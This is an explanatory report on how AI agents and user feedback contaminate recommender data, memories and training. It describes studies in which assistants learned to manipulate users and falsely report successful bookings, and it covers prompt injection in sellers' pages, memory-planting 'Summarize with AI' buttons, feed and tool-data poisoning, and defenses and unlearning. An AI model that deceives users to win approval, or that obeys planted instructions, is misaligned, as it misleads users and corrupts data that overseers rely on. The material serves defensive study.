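The researchers chose settings in which simulated users rewarded bad behavior, and they describe one of the four as unrealistic. The study therefore shows what such feedback can produce but doesn't measure how often it occurs with real customers. Llama-3-8B is also a small, old model, although the effect appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback misled real evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

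For bookings, a fairly simple remedy is for the developer to base the reward on the airline's confirmation rather than the user's rating, so that a false report of success earns nothing. Advice has no such confirmation, so developers are most tempted to rely on user ratings there, even though the ratings are least reliable for advice.

### Memory that confirms itself

A similar loop can form without training, through the notes an assistant keeps about its user. The assistant makes a choice, records it as the user's preference, and consults the note the next time.

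Suppose Ruth travels for work and doesn't care whether her hotel is near the station or on a quiet street. On the first trip her assistant happens to pick one near the station. She doesn't object, so it saves "prefers hotels near the station". If it always follows the note, every later booking will be near a station, and each one will seem to support the note.

The loop can occur even when the assistant allows for uncertainty. If it starts with one imaginary booking of each kind and then chooses at random in proportion to the bookings so far, it follows a well-known probability model called Pólya's urn. After ten trips, every split from 0–10 to 10–0 is equally likely, so there is a 36% chance (4 in 11) that at least nine of the ten hotels are of the same kind. If the assistant tossed a coin each time, the chance would be 2%. An analyst who saw nine station hotels out of ten would conclude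 that Ruth had a clear preference, when the uneven split came from luck on the first few trips.

Her accepting the bookings adds little evidence of what she prefers, because she never had to choose between hotels. Suppose people who like being near the station accept a station hotel 98% of the time, and people who would rather have quiet accept it 90% of the time. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that she is in the first group by only 1.09. If the chance starts at 50%, ten acceptances in a row raise it to 70%. A single choice from a list with both kinds of hotel could be stronger evidence. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second would pick the station hotel, picking it once raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

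This example is hypothetical, but real products have had the necessary parts. *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's privacy guide for its now-retired browser, describes an optional feature that turned browsing into notes about the user. One example note is "The user uses EatingWell to find dinner recipes". If ChatGPT had recommended EatingWell, the note would have recorded that suggestion as the user's habit. ChatGPT also drew on its saved memories when writing new notes, so an old mistake could influence how it interpreted later browsing. OpenAI deleted the page contents right after summarizing them and the summaries within seven days, but the notes could last much longer. As with Computer History, the evidence for a note could be gone before anyone questioned it.

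Memory can also strengthen the loops that involve training. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could train a model, even by accident, to behave harmfully only toward people with their profile, and that a memory feature could give the model that profile.

The assistant can avoid most of this by recording who made the choice. The note "Assistant chose a station hotel; Ruth did not object" is accurate and won't mislead the next session much, while "Ruth asked for a station hotel" records a real preference. The assistant could also occasionally ignore its notes when planning a trip and offer both kinds of hotel, which serves the same purpose as the random visits in the shop's test.

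### The case for learning from use

A developer might prefer to train only in simulations, where it controls everything, because real feedback can mislead in so many ways. Jackson and colleagues argue that the person is the hardest part to simulate. A developer can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but a simulated programmer won't want, notice or tolerate the same things as a real one. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake, and then behaves differently.

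Training on real use has produced sizable gains. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team used conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model read 535,737 exchanges and judged from each reply whether the engineer was satisfied. It had to quote the words it relied on and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It rated 76.6% of the replies as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. Engineers seldom praised good work and usually went on to the next request. The model was highly confident in 82% of its negative ratings and 19% of its neutral ones, which also suggests that most of the information comes from objections.

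The team compared ordinary training on these conversations with a method that made the model more likely to produce work that engineers liked and less likely to produce work they rejected. The second method raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 54.2% to 59.8%, and the score on an internal test from 14.8% to 28.1%.

In a separate comparison, leaving out the rejected work lowered the average on three tests from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving that work a weight of 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%. Even rejected answers contained a lot of competent code that the model could learn from.

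The method that worked best is a variant of the one Williams and colleagues used to produce manipulative models. Its feedback came from Qwen's engineers, who had technical expertise and could run the code, whereas Williams and colleagues used simulated users who couldn't see whether a booking had failed. The Qwen Team measured coding ability and faults such as inefficiency or misunderstanding but didn't test for manipulation, so its gains don't rule it out.

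Jackson and colleagues also respond to the worry about reward hacking by arguing that real users expose cheating that a simulation would reward with a higher score. Users are trying to get something done, so they complain or undo the work, and each attempted cheat becomes a bug report. The Qwen Team's results support the claim that simulations can reward cheating. In its simulated coding tasks, attempts in which the model retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. However, the team cut the share of test problems solved through shortcuts from 28.6% to 0.6% without help from users, by filtering out badly designed tasks and monitoring the model's actions.

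The second half holds for faults that users notice and dislike. Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and it doesn't attribute the discovery to users' complaints. The GPT-4o update passed its user trial because the users liked it, and the simulated users gave the false bookings good ratings because they couldn't see the error. A programmer will discover the cheat within minutes if the code won't run, but may not discover a security flaw until months after merging it. *SWE-chat* found that code written by agents introduced more vulnerabilities than code written by people.

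Cursor also expects agents to work for hours before they return to the user. Each response would then cover a complete result instead of a single edit, which Jackson and colleagues think will make feedback clearer but less frequent. The feedback will also be harder to trace to a cause. If Ruth rejects six hours of work, the developer has to determine which of several hundred actions was at fault.

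A developer that trains an assistant on its own use should keep at least one measure out of the reward, so that training can't inflate it. Claude Code sometimes asks users to rate how a session is going, and these ratings would be suitable because Anthropic's *Data usage* rules out using them to train models. If approvals rose for several releases while these ratings stayed flat, the model would probably be getting better at winning approval.

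### Which providers train on agent sessions

Developers need permission to use this data, and their policies differ. The table covers coding agents and one retired browsing agent.

| Product | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |
| Claude Code | Yes, if the training setting is on | Only if the customer opts in |
| Cursor | Yes, if Privacy Mode is off | No separate rule given |
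| ChatGPT agent (retired) | Yes, unless the user turned training off | No, by default |

On April 24, 2026, GitHub changed its policy on training with data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. The data includes "outputs accepted or modified by you", a signal that automatic approval distorts. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reported higher acceptance rates as a result, though accepting a suggestion may not mean that the user found it useful.

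Anthropic introduced its training setting in 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presents it as a choice that existing users had to make to continue using Claude after October 8, 2025. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the data can include whole conversations, coding sessions and material from Claude for Chrome. If Ruth had used Claude for Chrome to look for tents while the setting was on, the session could have become training data for a later Claude.

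Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* lists prompts, code and "editor actions" among the data it may train on when Privacy Mode is off. OpenAI was less clear about ChatGPT agent. One passage of the agent's help page allowed OpenAI to use content to improve its models unless the user had opted out, while another allowed this only if the user had opted in. The page included instructions for turning training off, which suggests it was on by default. Those terms may not apply to the agent's successor, ChatGPT Work.

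Because most of these policies exclude business accounts, the data over-represents individuals and hobby projects. It under-represents professional teams, whose members review one another's code and would provide some of the best evidence about whether an edit was good. The policies also sort data by account and consent, but don't distinguish changes a person accepted from those a setting or another agent accepted. Ruth's consent covers every acceptance under her account, including those she never saw.

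## Keeping deliberate manipulation out of the data

Most of the errors described so far were accidents. But anyone who earns money from a recommendation has a reason to plant data that makes it more likely or lowers a rival's ranking. Data poisoning is older than AI agents, but agents have added new places to do it.

| Where the data goes | What the attacker does | Whose choice it appears to be |
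|---|---|---|
| The shop's log, through fake accounts | Opens accounts that view, buy or rate | Customers who don't exist |
| The shop's log, through real customers' agents | Writes page text that sways agents | Real customers |
| An assistant's memory | Gets a false note saved | The user |
| Feedback used for training | Rates or accepts answers dishonestly | Ordinary users |

### From fake ratings to language models

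The oldest form of deliberate manipulation, the shilling attack, exploits collaborative filtering. A fake account imitates the tastes of real customers and also rates the attacker's product highly. The recommender then identifies the account as similar to those customers and recommends the product to them. Early fake profiles were often crude, and defenders learned to look for rating histories that no real shopper would have.

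*VirusCascade* (2026) traces how attacks moved from fabricated ratings to small changes in product descriptions and reviews, meant to mislead recommenders built on language models, and then to tampering with the stored memory of agents that make recommendations. Fake accounts have also become more convincing. In *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO*, Agate, Lo Re and colleagues (2025) built fake profiles by adapting the histories of real people on a similar service, because anomaly detectors easily spot profiles invented from scratch. A survey, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), describes language-model agents that pose as users, browse as people do and then give fraudulent ratings.

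Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that had an effect with 0.05%. The fake accounts linked the promoted item to another item that was easier to recommend. On Amazon book data, five fake accounts raised the share of targeted users who saw the promoted book in their top 20 recommendations from 0 to 0.38%. An older attack with the same number of accounts had no effect.

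That is a small effect on few people. The main results for the book data are all multiples of 0.095%, which suggests about 1,050 test users, so 0.38% would be four of them. On movie ratings, one fake account raised the rate only from 5.8% to 6.2%. The older attack changed it by more, but in the wrong direction. Mao and colleagues also didn't test the attack against limits on registration or bot detection. Their result still weakens the argument that large platforms are safe just because 1% of their users is a lot of accounts.

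### Why a steered agent is hard to spot

An attacker who can sway real customers' agents doesn't need fake accounts. Agents have to read sellers' pages, which the sellers control. Some sellers only exaggerate. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that fabricated authority and marketing hype influenced even highly capable models when they recommended products, papers or job candidates. Other sellers include instructions meant for the agent rather than the customer, which is called prompt injection.

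Suppose 5,000 agents read a tent's page in a month, and a change to the text makes 10% of them click on that tent instead of another. The seller has changed the behavior of 500 accounts by editing one page. That is 0.05% of the accounts on a platform with a million users, the same share as in the book experiment. Each click would probably do less damage than one in that experiment, since the seller can't design the rest of the account's history, but the clicks cost the seller almost nothing.

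They also come from accounts that look genuine. Software that looks for fake profiles typically checks things like the age of an account, whether several accounts share a payment card, and whether their histories are suspiciously alike. Ruth's account has years of orders, her own card and her own address. If a page steers her agent, the account has one misleading click among hundreds of genuine ones, so the shop has no reason to suspect it. Even if the shop detected the agent, it wouldn't know that the page had steered it.

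The shop is more likely to find the manipulation if it examines pages instead of accounts. For example, if agents' click rate on a tent jumps from 8% to 18% on the day the seller edits the page, while people's stays at 5%, someone should read the new text. The seller may only have added the weight and dimensions that agents had been looking for. To make this comparison, the shop has to record which version of a page each visitor saw.

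### Feeds that pull agents along

A recommender can do part of the attacker's work. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied agents that manage a person's social media account and can like posts. Their simulated platform scores each post as

*s* × (1 + *w* × *m*)

where *s* is the post's similarity to the user's profile, *m* is its average similarity to the last five posts the agent liked, and *w* is the weight of those likes, normally 1. Suppose an ordinary post has an *s* of 0.8 and an *m* of 0.6, for a score of 1.28. A planted post fits the user less well, with an *s* of 0.75, but resembles what the agent recently liked, with an *m* of 0.9. It scores 1.43 and ranks higher.

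The researchers mixed 200 planted posts with 2,000 ordinary ones. Some planted posts were close to the user's interests and others were progressively further away, so that liking the near ones would bring in the far ones. The researchers ran 400 rounds for each of 50 user profiles, showing the agent ten posts at a time. With all six models, the furthest group grew to fill half the feed, after about 180 to 250 rounds on average. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts became candidates for the feed even though they weren't similar enough to the profile to qualify on that basis.

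The experiment favored the attacker. One post in eleven was planted, no other users were active, and the attacker knew the user's biography. Still, the attack needed no fake accounts. The likes belong to the user's account, so a person who later opened the app would see a feed shaped partly by the planted posts.

A feed can also shift an agent's decisions when none of its posts are false or malicious. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, had agents read 50 ordinary posts about remote work and then choose a company policy. Meta's small Llama 3.2-3B model recommended remote work as the default in all 50 trials with a balanced feed. When 40 of the posts favored the office and 10 were neutral, it recommended a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 trials. Changing only the order of the posts had no significant effect. Google's Gemma 4-e4b chose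 the hybrid policy every time, regardless of the feed.

Usman also tested three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent on six decisions about remote work. None showed a statistically significant shift after 45 one-sided documents, although the study was too small to prove they were immune. In seven other model families, warning the agent that an untrusted system had chosen the documents barely helped on average. The posts were synthetic and covered one subject, so the results may not apply to tents.

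The study offers a short test that uses five one-sided documents. In three model families held back for checking, the effect of those five predicted the effect of 45 different documents fairly well. The test flagged 9 of the 13 cases with a sizable shift and none of the five without one. A shop or an agent's developer could run it on its own subject before relying on a model, but should also try some full-length feeds, since the test missed four cases.

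### Corrupted data in a financial adviser

Agents also rely on tools, such as a service that supplies stock data. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool returns false information. They used seven models to replay 23-step conversations between ten investors and an AI adviser. Each conversation ran once with correct data and once with data that made risky stocks look safe and safe ones look risky.

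With correct data, the adviser recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the customer in 46% to 78% of turns, depending on the model. This range was high partly because the adviser had only ten stocks to choose from. With the false data, it rose to 65% to 93%. No agent explicitly questioned the false data in any of the 1,563 turns that contained it.

The usual measure of recommendation quality did not detect the problem. It compares the adviser's list with an expert ranking, and its average in the corrupted runs was 99% to 125% of the clean result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of unsuitable advice, 93%, but its quality score did not change. The expert ranking was the same for every customer, so swapping a safe stock for a risky one with a similar grade did not lower the score. When Wu and colleagues gave unsuitable stocks a grade of zero, the corrupted runs scored only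 51% to 74% as high as the clean ones.

The false data also affected the adviser's stored record of the customer's risk tolerance, goals and constraints, which the model could update after each turn. The records from the clean and corrupted runs differed by 12% to 46%, where 0% means identical and 100% means completely different. An error in the stock data can therefore cause an error in the customer's record, which the adviser may keep using after someone has corrected the stock data.

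The researchers point out that simple checks would catch data this wrong. Subtler changes are more worrying. Biased headlines alone, with every number correct, significantly changed the recommendations and passed all the consistency checks.

### Attacks between connected recommendation agents

In some experimental recommenders, a language-model agent represents each user and another represents each product. The agents keep written memories and revise them after every exchange, so a false idea can spread from one agent to the next. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026, RecSys conference) measured this spread among 100 user agents and the agents for a catalog of films.

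The researchers compromised 25% of the agents on each side and planted harmless marker ideas, such as an obscure theatrical genre. They counted how many of the other agents had the idea in their memories. The table shows two of their attacks, each with one defense, in the setup with 100 films.

| Attack and defense | Agents | No defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| False ideas spread by compromised agents; defense isolates suspected attackers | Users | 32.2% | 5.9% |
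| | Films | 62.5% | 47.4% |
| False ideas placed in well-connected films; defense tracks where content came from | Users | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| | Films | 73.7% | 52.6% |

Isolating suspected attackers worked well for users but much less well for films. With fewer films per exchange, it didn't help the films at all. A shop that checked only its customers' profiles could conclude that the defense had worked while half of its product descriptions were still contaminated.

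Hu and colleagues also found that planted ideas lasted longer than odd wording. Each time an agent updated its memory, the model rewrote it as a clean summary, correcting strange spellings but keeping the false idea, so anyone reviewing the memory later would see a normal sentence in the model's own style. Systems built on newer models were harder to attack. The experiment used one film dataset and an unusually large share of compromised agents, so it is more useful for comparing defenses than for predicting how far an attack would spread in a real shop.

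### Planted memories

Companies have already tried to plant notes in assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies. Most involved a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

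All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Some probably thought of the technique as marketing, since free tools offer it as a way to improve a site's visibility. If an assistant saved such a note, it could favor the company months later, when the user had forgotten the button. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a whole site may also trust comments strangers leave there.

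The report counts attempts, not successes. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported in its Copilot. The report also describes two other methods attackers can use, which are hiding an instruction in a document, email or page that the assistant processes and persuading users to paste one in themselves.

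### Dishonest feedback

Ratings that developers use for training are open to the same abuse. An attacker needs to supply a large share of the feedback on only one subject. Suppose a developer collects a million ratings, of which 200 compare two answers about tents. Honest users prefer answer A to answer B by 110 to 90. If 50 dishonest raters then choose B, B wins by 140 to 110. The fake ratings are 0.005% of the total but 20% of those about tents.

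In Williams and colleagues' study, 2% of simulated users were enough to teach the model to behave harmfully. These users weren't attackers, so the study doesn't show how hard it would be to deliberately attack a commercial assistant. Still, a developer should look for changes in narrow groups of users and subjects, not just in overall satisfaction.

### Fake listening on Deezer

Music streaming services attract fake plays on a large scale because they pay royalties according to what people play. The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) describes fraudsters who upload thousands of AI-generated songs to trigger recommendations and divert royalties from artists. Deezer (2026), the French streaming service, reported that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, depending on the month, compared with 8% of streams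 across its whole catalog. The Star misreports the 85% as the share of fraudulent streams that Deezer removed, but the figure doesn't measure how much fraud Deezer missed.

Automated listening is distinct from AI-made music, because bots also play songs by human bands and some AI-generated songs have human listeners. Deezer's figures give a rough estimate of the overlap. Fully AI-generated tracks received at most 3% of streams, and at most 85% of those were fake, so fake plays of these tracks made up at most about 2.6% of all streams. Since 8% of all streams were fake, at least two-thirds of the detected fake listening was to other music.

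Deezer handles AI-generated tracks and fraudulent streams separately. It keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, and had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). It also withholds royalties for any stream it identifies as fraudulent, whoever made the music. Deezer doesn't mention in its announcements whether it removes those streams from the data that trains its recommender. If it doesn't remove them, bots could still push a human band's song into other people's recommendations, even though the bots' streams earn no royalties.

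Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that its tool for detecting AI-generated audio misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Deezer receives about 90,000 AI tracks a day, roughly half of all uploads at the peak. At those rates, the tool would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag up to nine by human musicians, who could lose their place in recommendations. Deezer applies its AI tag to whole albums to reduce such mistakes. It gives no error rates for detecting fake listening.

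### Limiting the influence of one account or group

The simplest defense is to cap how much one account can contribute. Suppose 2,000 honest customers view a tent once each, and five fake accounts view it 400 times each. The fake accounts supply half the views. If the shop counts no more than three views per account, the fake accounts supply 15 of 2,015 views, or less than 1%.

The cap also reduces the influence of the keenest genuine customers, such as a scout leader who compares thirty tents and may know more about tents than anyone else in the log. The cap does nothing about steered agents, since 500 accounts can each make one misleading click and stay under the limit. A shop could also limit how far agents' actions alone can raise a product in a week, but that would slow the rise of good new products too.

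A limit can also apply to influence over time. In the social media example, the ordinary post would outrank the planted one if *w* were below about 0.26. Xing and colleagues found that posts far from the user's interests arrived sooner when likes had more weight. A low weight makes the feed slower to learn what the user enjoys, so a platform might apply it only to agents' likes.

Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with one that a few extreme values can't move far, such as the median. It is less useful for star ratings, because no rating can be higher than five stars. Suppose a tent has four ratings at each level from one to five stars, so that the mean and the median are both 3. Five fake five-star ratings raise the mean to 3.4 and the median to 4.

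The median works better for comparing groups. Suppose the shop calculates how often people and each of four operators' agents choose a tent, and gets 5%, 6%, 4%, 5% and 40%. The mean is 12%, but the median is 5%. Using the median could limit the effect of steered agents, because text that sways one model often doesn't affect another. But it would also hide a real difference, for example if the fourth operator's assistant were popular with hikers, and it fails if the text sways most of the models.

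### Waiting before learning

A recommender can also wait before it trains on new actions. If a fraud team finds 10% of the remaining fake accounts each day, 23% are still undetected after two weeks and 4% after 30 days. Waiting also leaves time for returns and complaints, which may be the only sign that a page steered a real customer's agent.

The delay does little harm for tents in winter but a lot for news, where an article may be worthless by the time the recommender has learned who likes it. It would also defeat the purpose of training an assistant on fresh data, as Cursor does in its five-hour cycles. A less disruptive compromise is to delay only the actions that would move a ranking or a reward unusually far, though a patient attacker can stay below the threshold.

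### Rules for saving memories

A sensible rule is that an assistant may save a preference to memory only if the user stated it, and must ask before saving anything from a page, file or tool. The buttons in Microsoft's report could get around this rule because they put a company's words in the box where users type, and software that trusted everything in that box would treat those words as the user's own. An assistant should treat text filled in by a link as untrusted, even after the user presses enter.

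Users who are asked for approval may not catch the manipulation. Most of Anthropic's testers let a clearly dangerous command through, and people would probably pay even less attention to a request to save a harmless-looking note. The assistant should therefore ask rarely and show where the note came from, as in "This website asked to be remembered as a trusted source". It could also refuse to save a page's claims about its own trustworthiness. A user who wants to save a favorite recipe site would then have to type the request.

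Microsoft lists further safeguards, including filters for known attacks, separation of users' instructions from outside content, and a page where users can view and delete saved memories. Deletion works only if the user recognizes that a memory is false. This can be hard because a model may have rewritten the memory in ordinary language, so each memory should carry a label showing where it came from and a link to the source.

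### Actions taken after reading untrusted content

The strictest defense marks every action an agent takes after reading text from an outsider, and prevents those actions from being recorded as the user's preferences. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular page was malicious. The agent can still shop, and the shop can still use the agent's clicks for the current task.

A shopping agent does nearly everything after reading text that a seller wrote. Of Ruth's forty page views, at least thirty-nine came after the agent had read a seller's description, and the list of search results may have influenced the first one too. In practice, the rule therefore excludes almost all agents' actions from the training data, with the same loss of information about people who delegate most of their shopping.

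A narrower version would let an action count if the request fully determined it. When someone asks for the usual printer paper and the agent orders exactly that, the seller's text could not have changed the result. To check this, the shop would need the original request or a signed summary of it, which many customers won't want to share. Choices that people make themselves would also count, including Ruth's swap to a three-person tent. Sellers' text may still have influenced her choice somewhat, because she was replacing a tent that her agent had picked after reading forty sellers' pages.

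## Finding and undoing contamination

A shop that labels agents carefully can still train on their actions by mistake. Suppose that on November 2, 2026, a software update breaks the shop's logging, so every action enters the log with the actor field set to "person". Nobody notices until November 23, when an analyst sees that the share of page views labeled "agent" fell from 14% to zero right after the update. By then the recommender, which retrains every night, has learned from three weeks of agents' actions as if people had taken them. Those actions include the forty tent views that Ruth's agent made on November 12.

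### The first day

The shop should fix the logging code before it repairs anything else, or the contamination will come back. *Delete a user profile*, a page in the documentation for Algolia's personalization software, warns that if a shop deletes a profile but keeps sending events, the software builds a new profile from them.

The old labels take longer to correct. If the shop keeps agents' signatures for 14 days, it can relabel the signed requests from November 9 onward. It no longer has the first week's signatures, so it should change that week's labels to "unknown" instead of guessing.

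Retraining should stop the same day, before anyone knows how far the damage has spread. The shop should also stop sending out customer lists and keep all old versions of the model, since it may need one. According to AWS's *Deleting resources*, nobody can reverse a deletion in Amazon Personalize, a service that trains recommenders for other companies. New tents will go unranked during a pause of a few days, which most shops can tolerate.

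Next, the shop has to find its derived data, meaning everything it computed from the log. This includes embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent customers and products.

| Derived data | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | Ruth appears to like camping | Recompute from the corrected log |
| Embeddings | Ruth's moved closer to those of campers | Retrain |
| Audience lists | Ruth joined "campers", and an advertiser received the list | Rebuild the list and replace the advertiser's copy |
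| Assistant memories | The shop's assistant noted an interest in camping | Correct or delete the note |
| Model versions | 21 nightly versions learned from agents | Restore, retrain or unlearn |
| Examples for the agent detector | Known agents became examples of people | Relabel before training the next detector |

This is much easier if the shop has recorded which data and which model version produced each item. Otherwise, it has to assume everything it computed since November 2 is wrong. The shop also has to deal separately with copies outside its systems. AWS's *Deleting users and their data with a data deletion job* notes that the job doesn't remove a customer from recommendation files the shop has already exported.

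### Why deleting the views isn't enough

Suppose the shop keeps a camping score for each customer, from 0 to 1. Each view of camping gear moves the score a tenth of the way to 1, and each view of anything else moves it a tenth of the way to 0. After forty tent views, Ruth's score has risen from 0 to 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 0.985. If the shop then deletes all forty views from its log, the score stays at 0.985, because the shop stored it separately and nothing recalculates it. Ruth would have to view 22 products that aren't camping gear to bring it below 0.1.

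The shop can quickly recalculate Ruth's score from the corrected log. A trained model is harder to correct because it doesn't store her product views in one place. Each view slightly changed weights that the model also uses for other customers, and later training built on those changes. Even after the shop deletes all records of Ruth's errand from her account, Tom may still see desk lamps because of it.

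### Measuring the harm on people

The shop needs to test its models on choices that people certainly made, so it should use volunteers' choices rather than its log for those three weeks. A small overall decline can hide a large one among the customers affected. Suppose the November 1 version puts the right product in its top ten for 30% of volunteers and the November 22 version does so for 29.4%. If the whole decline came from the 5% of volunteers whose agents were active during the fault, the figure for that group fell from 30% to 18%. A shop with 1,000 volunteers would have only 50 in that group, so it should recruit more people like them before drawing conclusions.

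### Three ways to repair the model

The shop can restore the model from November 1, retrain without the agents' actions, or use machine unlearning, which adjusts an existing model to remove the effect of particular data.

| Repair | Typical time | Guarantee | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the earlier version | Minutes | The model learned nothing from the faulty period | It also lacks three weeks of people's choices |
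| Retrain without the affected records | Hours to a day | The removed records had no direct effect on the new model | Computing cost, and any agents the shop missed remain |
| Unlearn | Seconds to minutes | Usually none | It may leave some influence behind or damage other recommendations |

A restored model uses customers' recent histories to make recommendations. If the forty tent views remain in Ruth's history, it will still recommend sleeping bags to her, so the shop has to correct the histories as well.

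Even after the shop removes the agents' actions, people's clicks from those three weeks still reflect rankings that the agents influenced, so it should divide those clicks by exposure or give that period less weight. For a single incident like this, the shop should probably restore the old version immediately and retrain overnight. Unlearning is more useful when small deletion requests arrive every day or a full retraining is very expensive.

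### How unlearning works

Many unlearning methods estimate how the weights would have differed without the deleted records. A standard approximation is

new weights ≈ old weights + *H*⁻¹*g*

where *g* is the gradient of the error on the deleted records, which shows how that error changes as the weights change, and *H* measures how sharply the total error curves. In a model with only one weight, the average number of tent views per customer, the calculation is simple. Suppose nine customers viewed two tents each and Ruth's account viewed forty, so the average is 5.8. Using half the squared error, *g* is 5.8 − 40, or −34.2, and *H* is 10, the number of customers. The formula lowers the average to 2.38. The right answer is 2, so the estimate removes most of the error but not all of it.

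A real recommender has millions of weights, so calculating *H* exactly would take too long. *Obliviate* (Prakash, Singh and colleagues, 2026) approximates it with statistics left over from training. The method limits the correction to a small add-on to the model, then trains the add-on to rank deleted items lower while keeping other predictions close to the originals.

Their test resembles the shop's incident, because they added false actions to the accounts of 20% of real users and then tried to remove the effect of those actions. On reviews from Yelp, unlearning took 57 seconds with one type of recommender, compared with 1,984 seconds for retraining. But it recovered only a little over a third of the accuracy that retraining did. Recall at 20 was 5.14% with the false data, 5.30% after unlearning and 5.59% after retraining.

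Another approach splits the data among several smaller models, so that a deletion requires retraining only the ones that used the deleted records. This works poorly when those records are spread across the models. If a shop divided its customers randomly among ten models and needed to correct 50 accounts, each model would have a 99.5% chance of needing retraining. Prakash and colleagues found that one such method took 1,923 seconds to remove the false actions, compared with 1,893 seconds for retraining everything.

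### Where unlearning fails

In *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on nine datasets. In one test, they added spam equal to 1% of the training data to a log of online shopping sessions, then removed it in batches of 256 fake users. A method called SCIF, which uses an estimate like the one above, matched the ranking quality of a retrained model. Four others were between 21% and almost 100% worse, and the calculations for the remaining two failed. The worst method adds random noise to the weights before repairing them, and the damage probably accumulated from batch to batch.

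At least one unlearning method matched retraining for most combinations of task and dataset, but no method matched it for all of them. A shop would therefore have to test several on its own recommender. Team leaders at large European companies told the researchers that their recommenders reflect deletion requests only after weekly or monthly retraining, which can take a day. They doubted that existing unlearning methods were efficient enough to use.

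SCIF was the most consistent method in that benchmark, but it did badly in a later study of generative recommenders, which produce each recommendation as a series of codes. *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used fake accounts to promote one product and measured how often it appeared in users' top ten recommendations. On toy purchases, the contaminated model's rate differed from that of a clean, retrained model by an average of 0.22 percentage points. SCIF increased that difference to 1.23 points.

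Removing a promotion can also harm recommendations for similar products, because they share codes with the promoted one. On beauty products, a common removal method kept overall ranking quality at 97% of the clean model's, but only 87% for shoppers whose next purchase had the same first code as the promoted product. A stricter version that removed the promotion completely also kept overall quality at 97%, but quality for those shoppers fell to 73%. In the shop's case, removing false interest in one tent could harm recommendations for people who want other tents.

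The paper's own method adds a term that controls how likely the model is to recommend similar products. It kept the overall figure at 97% and raised the figure for the affected shoppers to 108%. The extra 8% isn't necessarily an improvement, since the aim was to match the clean model. These estimates are rough because they come from only 523 test cases.

### Checking that the repair worked

The best check is to compare the repaired model with one trained without the affected records. This requires a full retraining, so a shop that relies on unlearning could run the check every month as an audit rather than after every repair.

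The shop should compare the repaired model with clean ones by their recommendations instead of their weights, because two models trained on the same data from different random starting points can have very different weights. Their recommendations also differ somewhat, so the shop should train several clean models to find the normal range. If tent 19 appears in 1.8% to 2.2% of the clean models' lists, a repaired model that shows it in 2.1% passes, and one that never shows it fails because some people do want that tent.

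Auditors sometimes use a membership inference attack, which tries to work out from a model's behavior whether a particular record was in its training data. If the attack succeeds after unlearning, the repair has failed, but Lubitzsch and colleagues point out in *ERASE* that a stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one fails.

The shop should report results separately for customers whose agents were active, for people who resemble those customers, such as Tom, and for buyers of the products the agents viewed most. It should look at the worst results in each group as well as the average, because a repair isn't finished if it helps most of Ruth's group but leaves a few people with pages full of camping gear.

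The shop should repeat its checks after each of the first few retrainings, because a backup or an advertiser's old list could bring the false records back. It can also send a test agent through its own site every day and check that the agent's actions are still labeled "agent" when they reach the training data. An automatic alert for sudden drops in the share of agent views would have caught the original fault within a day.

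### What a customer can do

Ruth is often the first person who could notice the mistake. To correct it, she would need to see why the shop inferred that she likes camping, mark the errand as "not me", and delete the history and anything built on it.

The privacy guide for OpenAI's retired Atlas browser described some of these controls. Users could view the memories ChatGPT had made from their browsing and archive any they didn't want it to use. Deleting browsing history also deleted the memories based on it, but deleting all chats did not. A memory like the EatingWell note included the name of the site it came from, but OpenAI didn't describe a way to see the exact visits behind it, or to mark a visit as made by an agent or for someone else.

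Tools for businesses can also remove too much. Amazon Personalize's deletion job takes a list of customers and removes all their data. If Ruth's shop used it to remove the data from the tent errand, the job would erase the data on her own purchases too. The job can take a day, and AWS can't guarantee that it will clear the data from the models if any training or importing happens while it runs.

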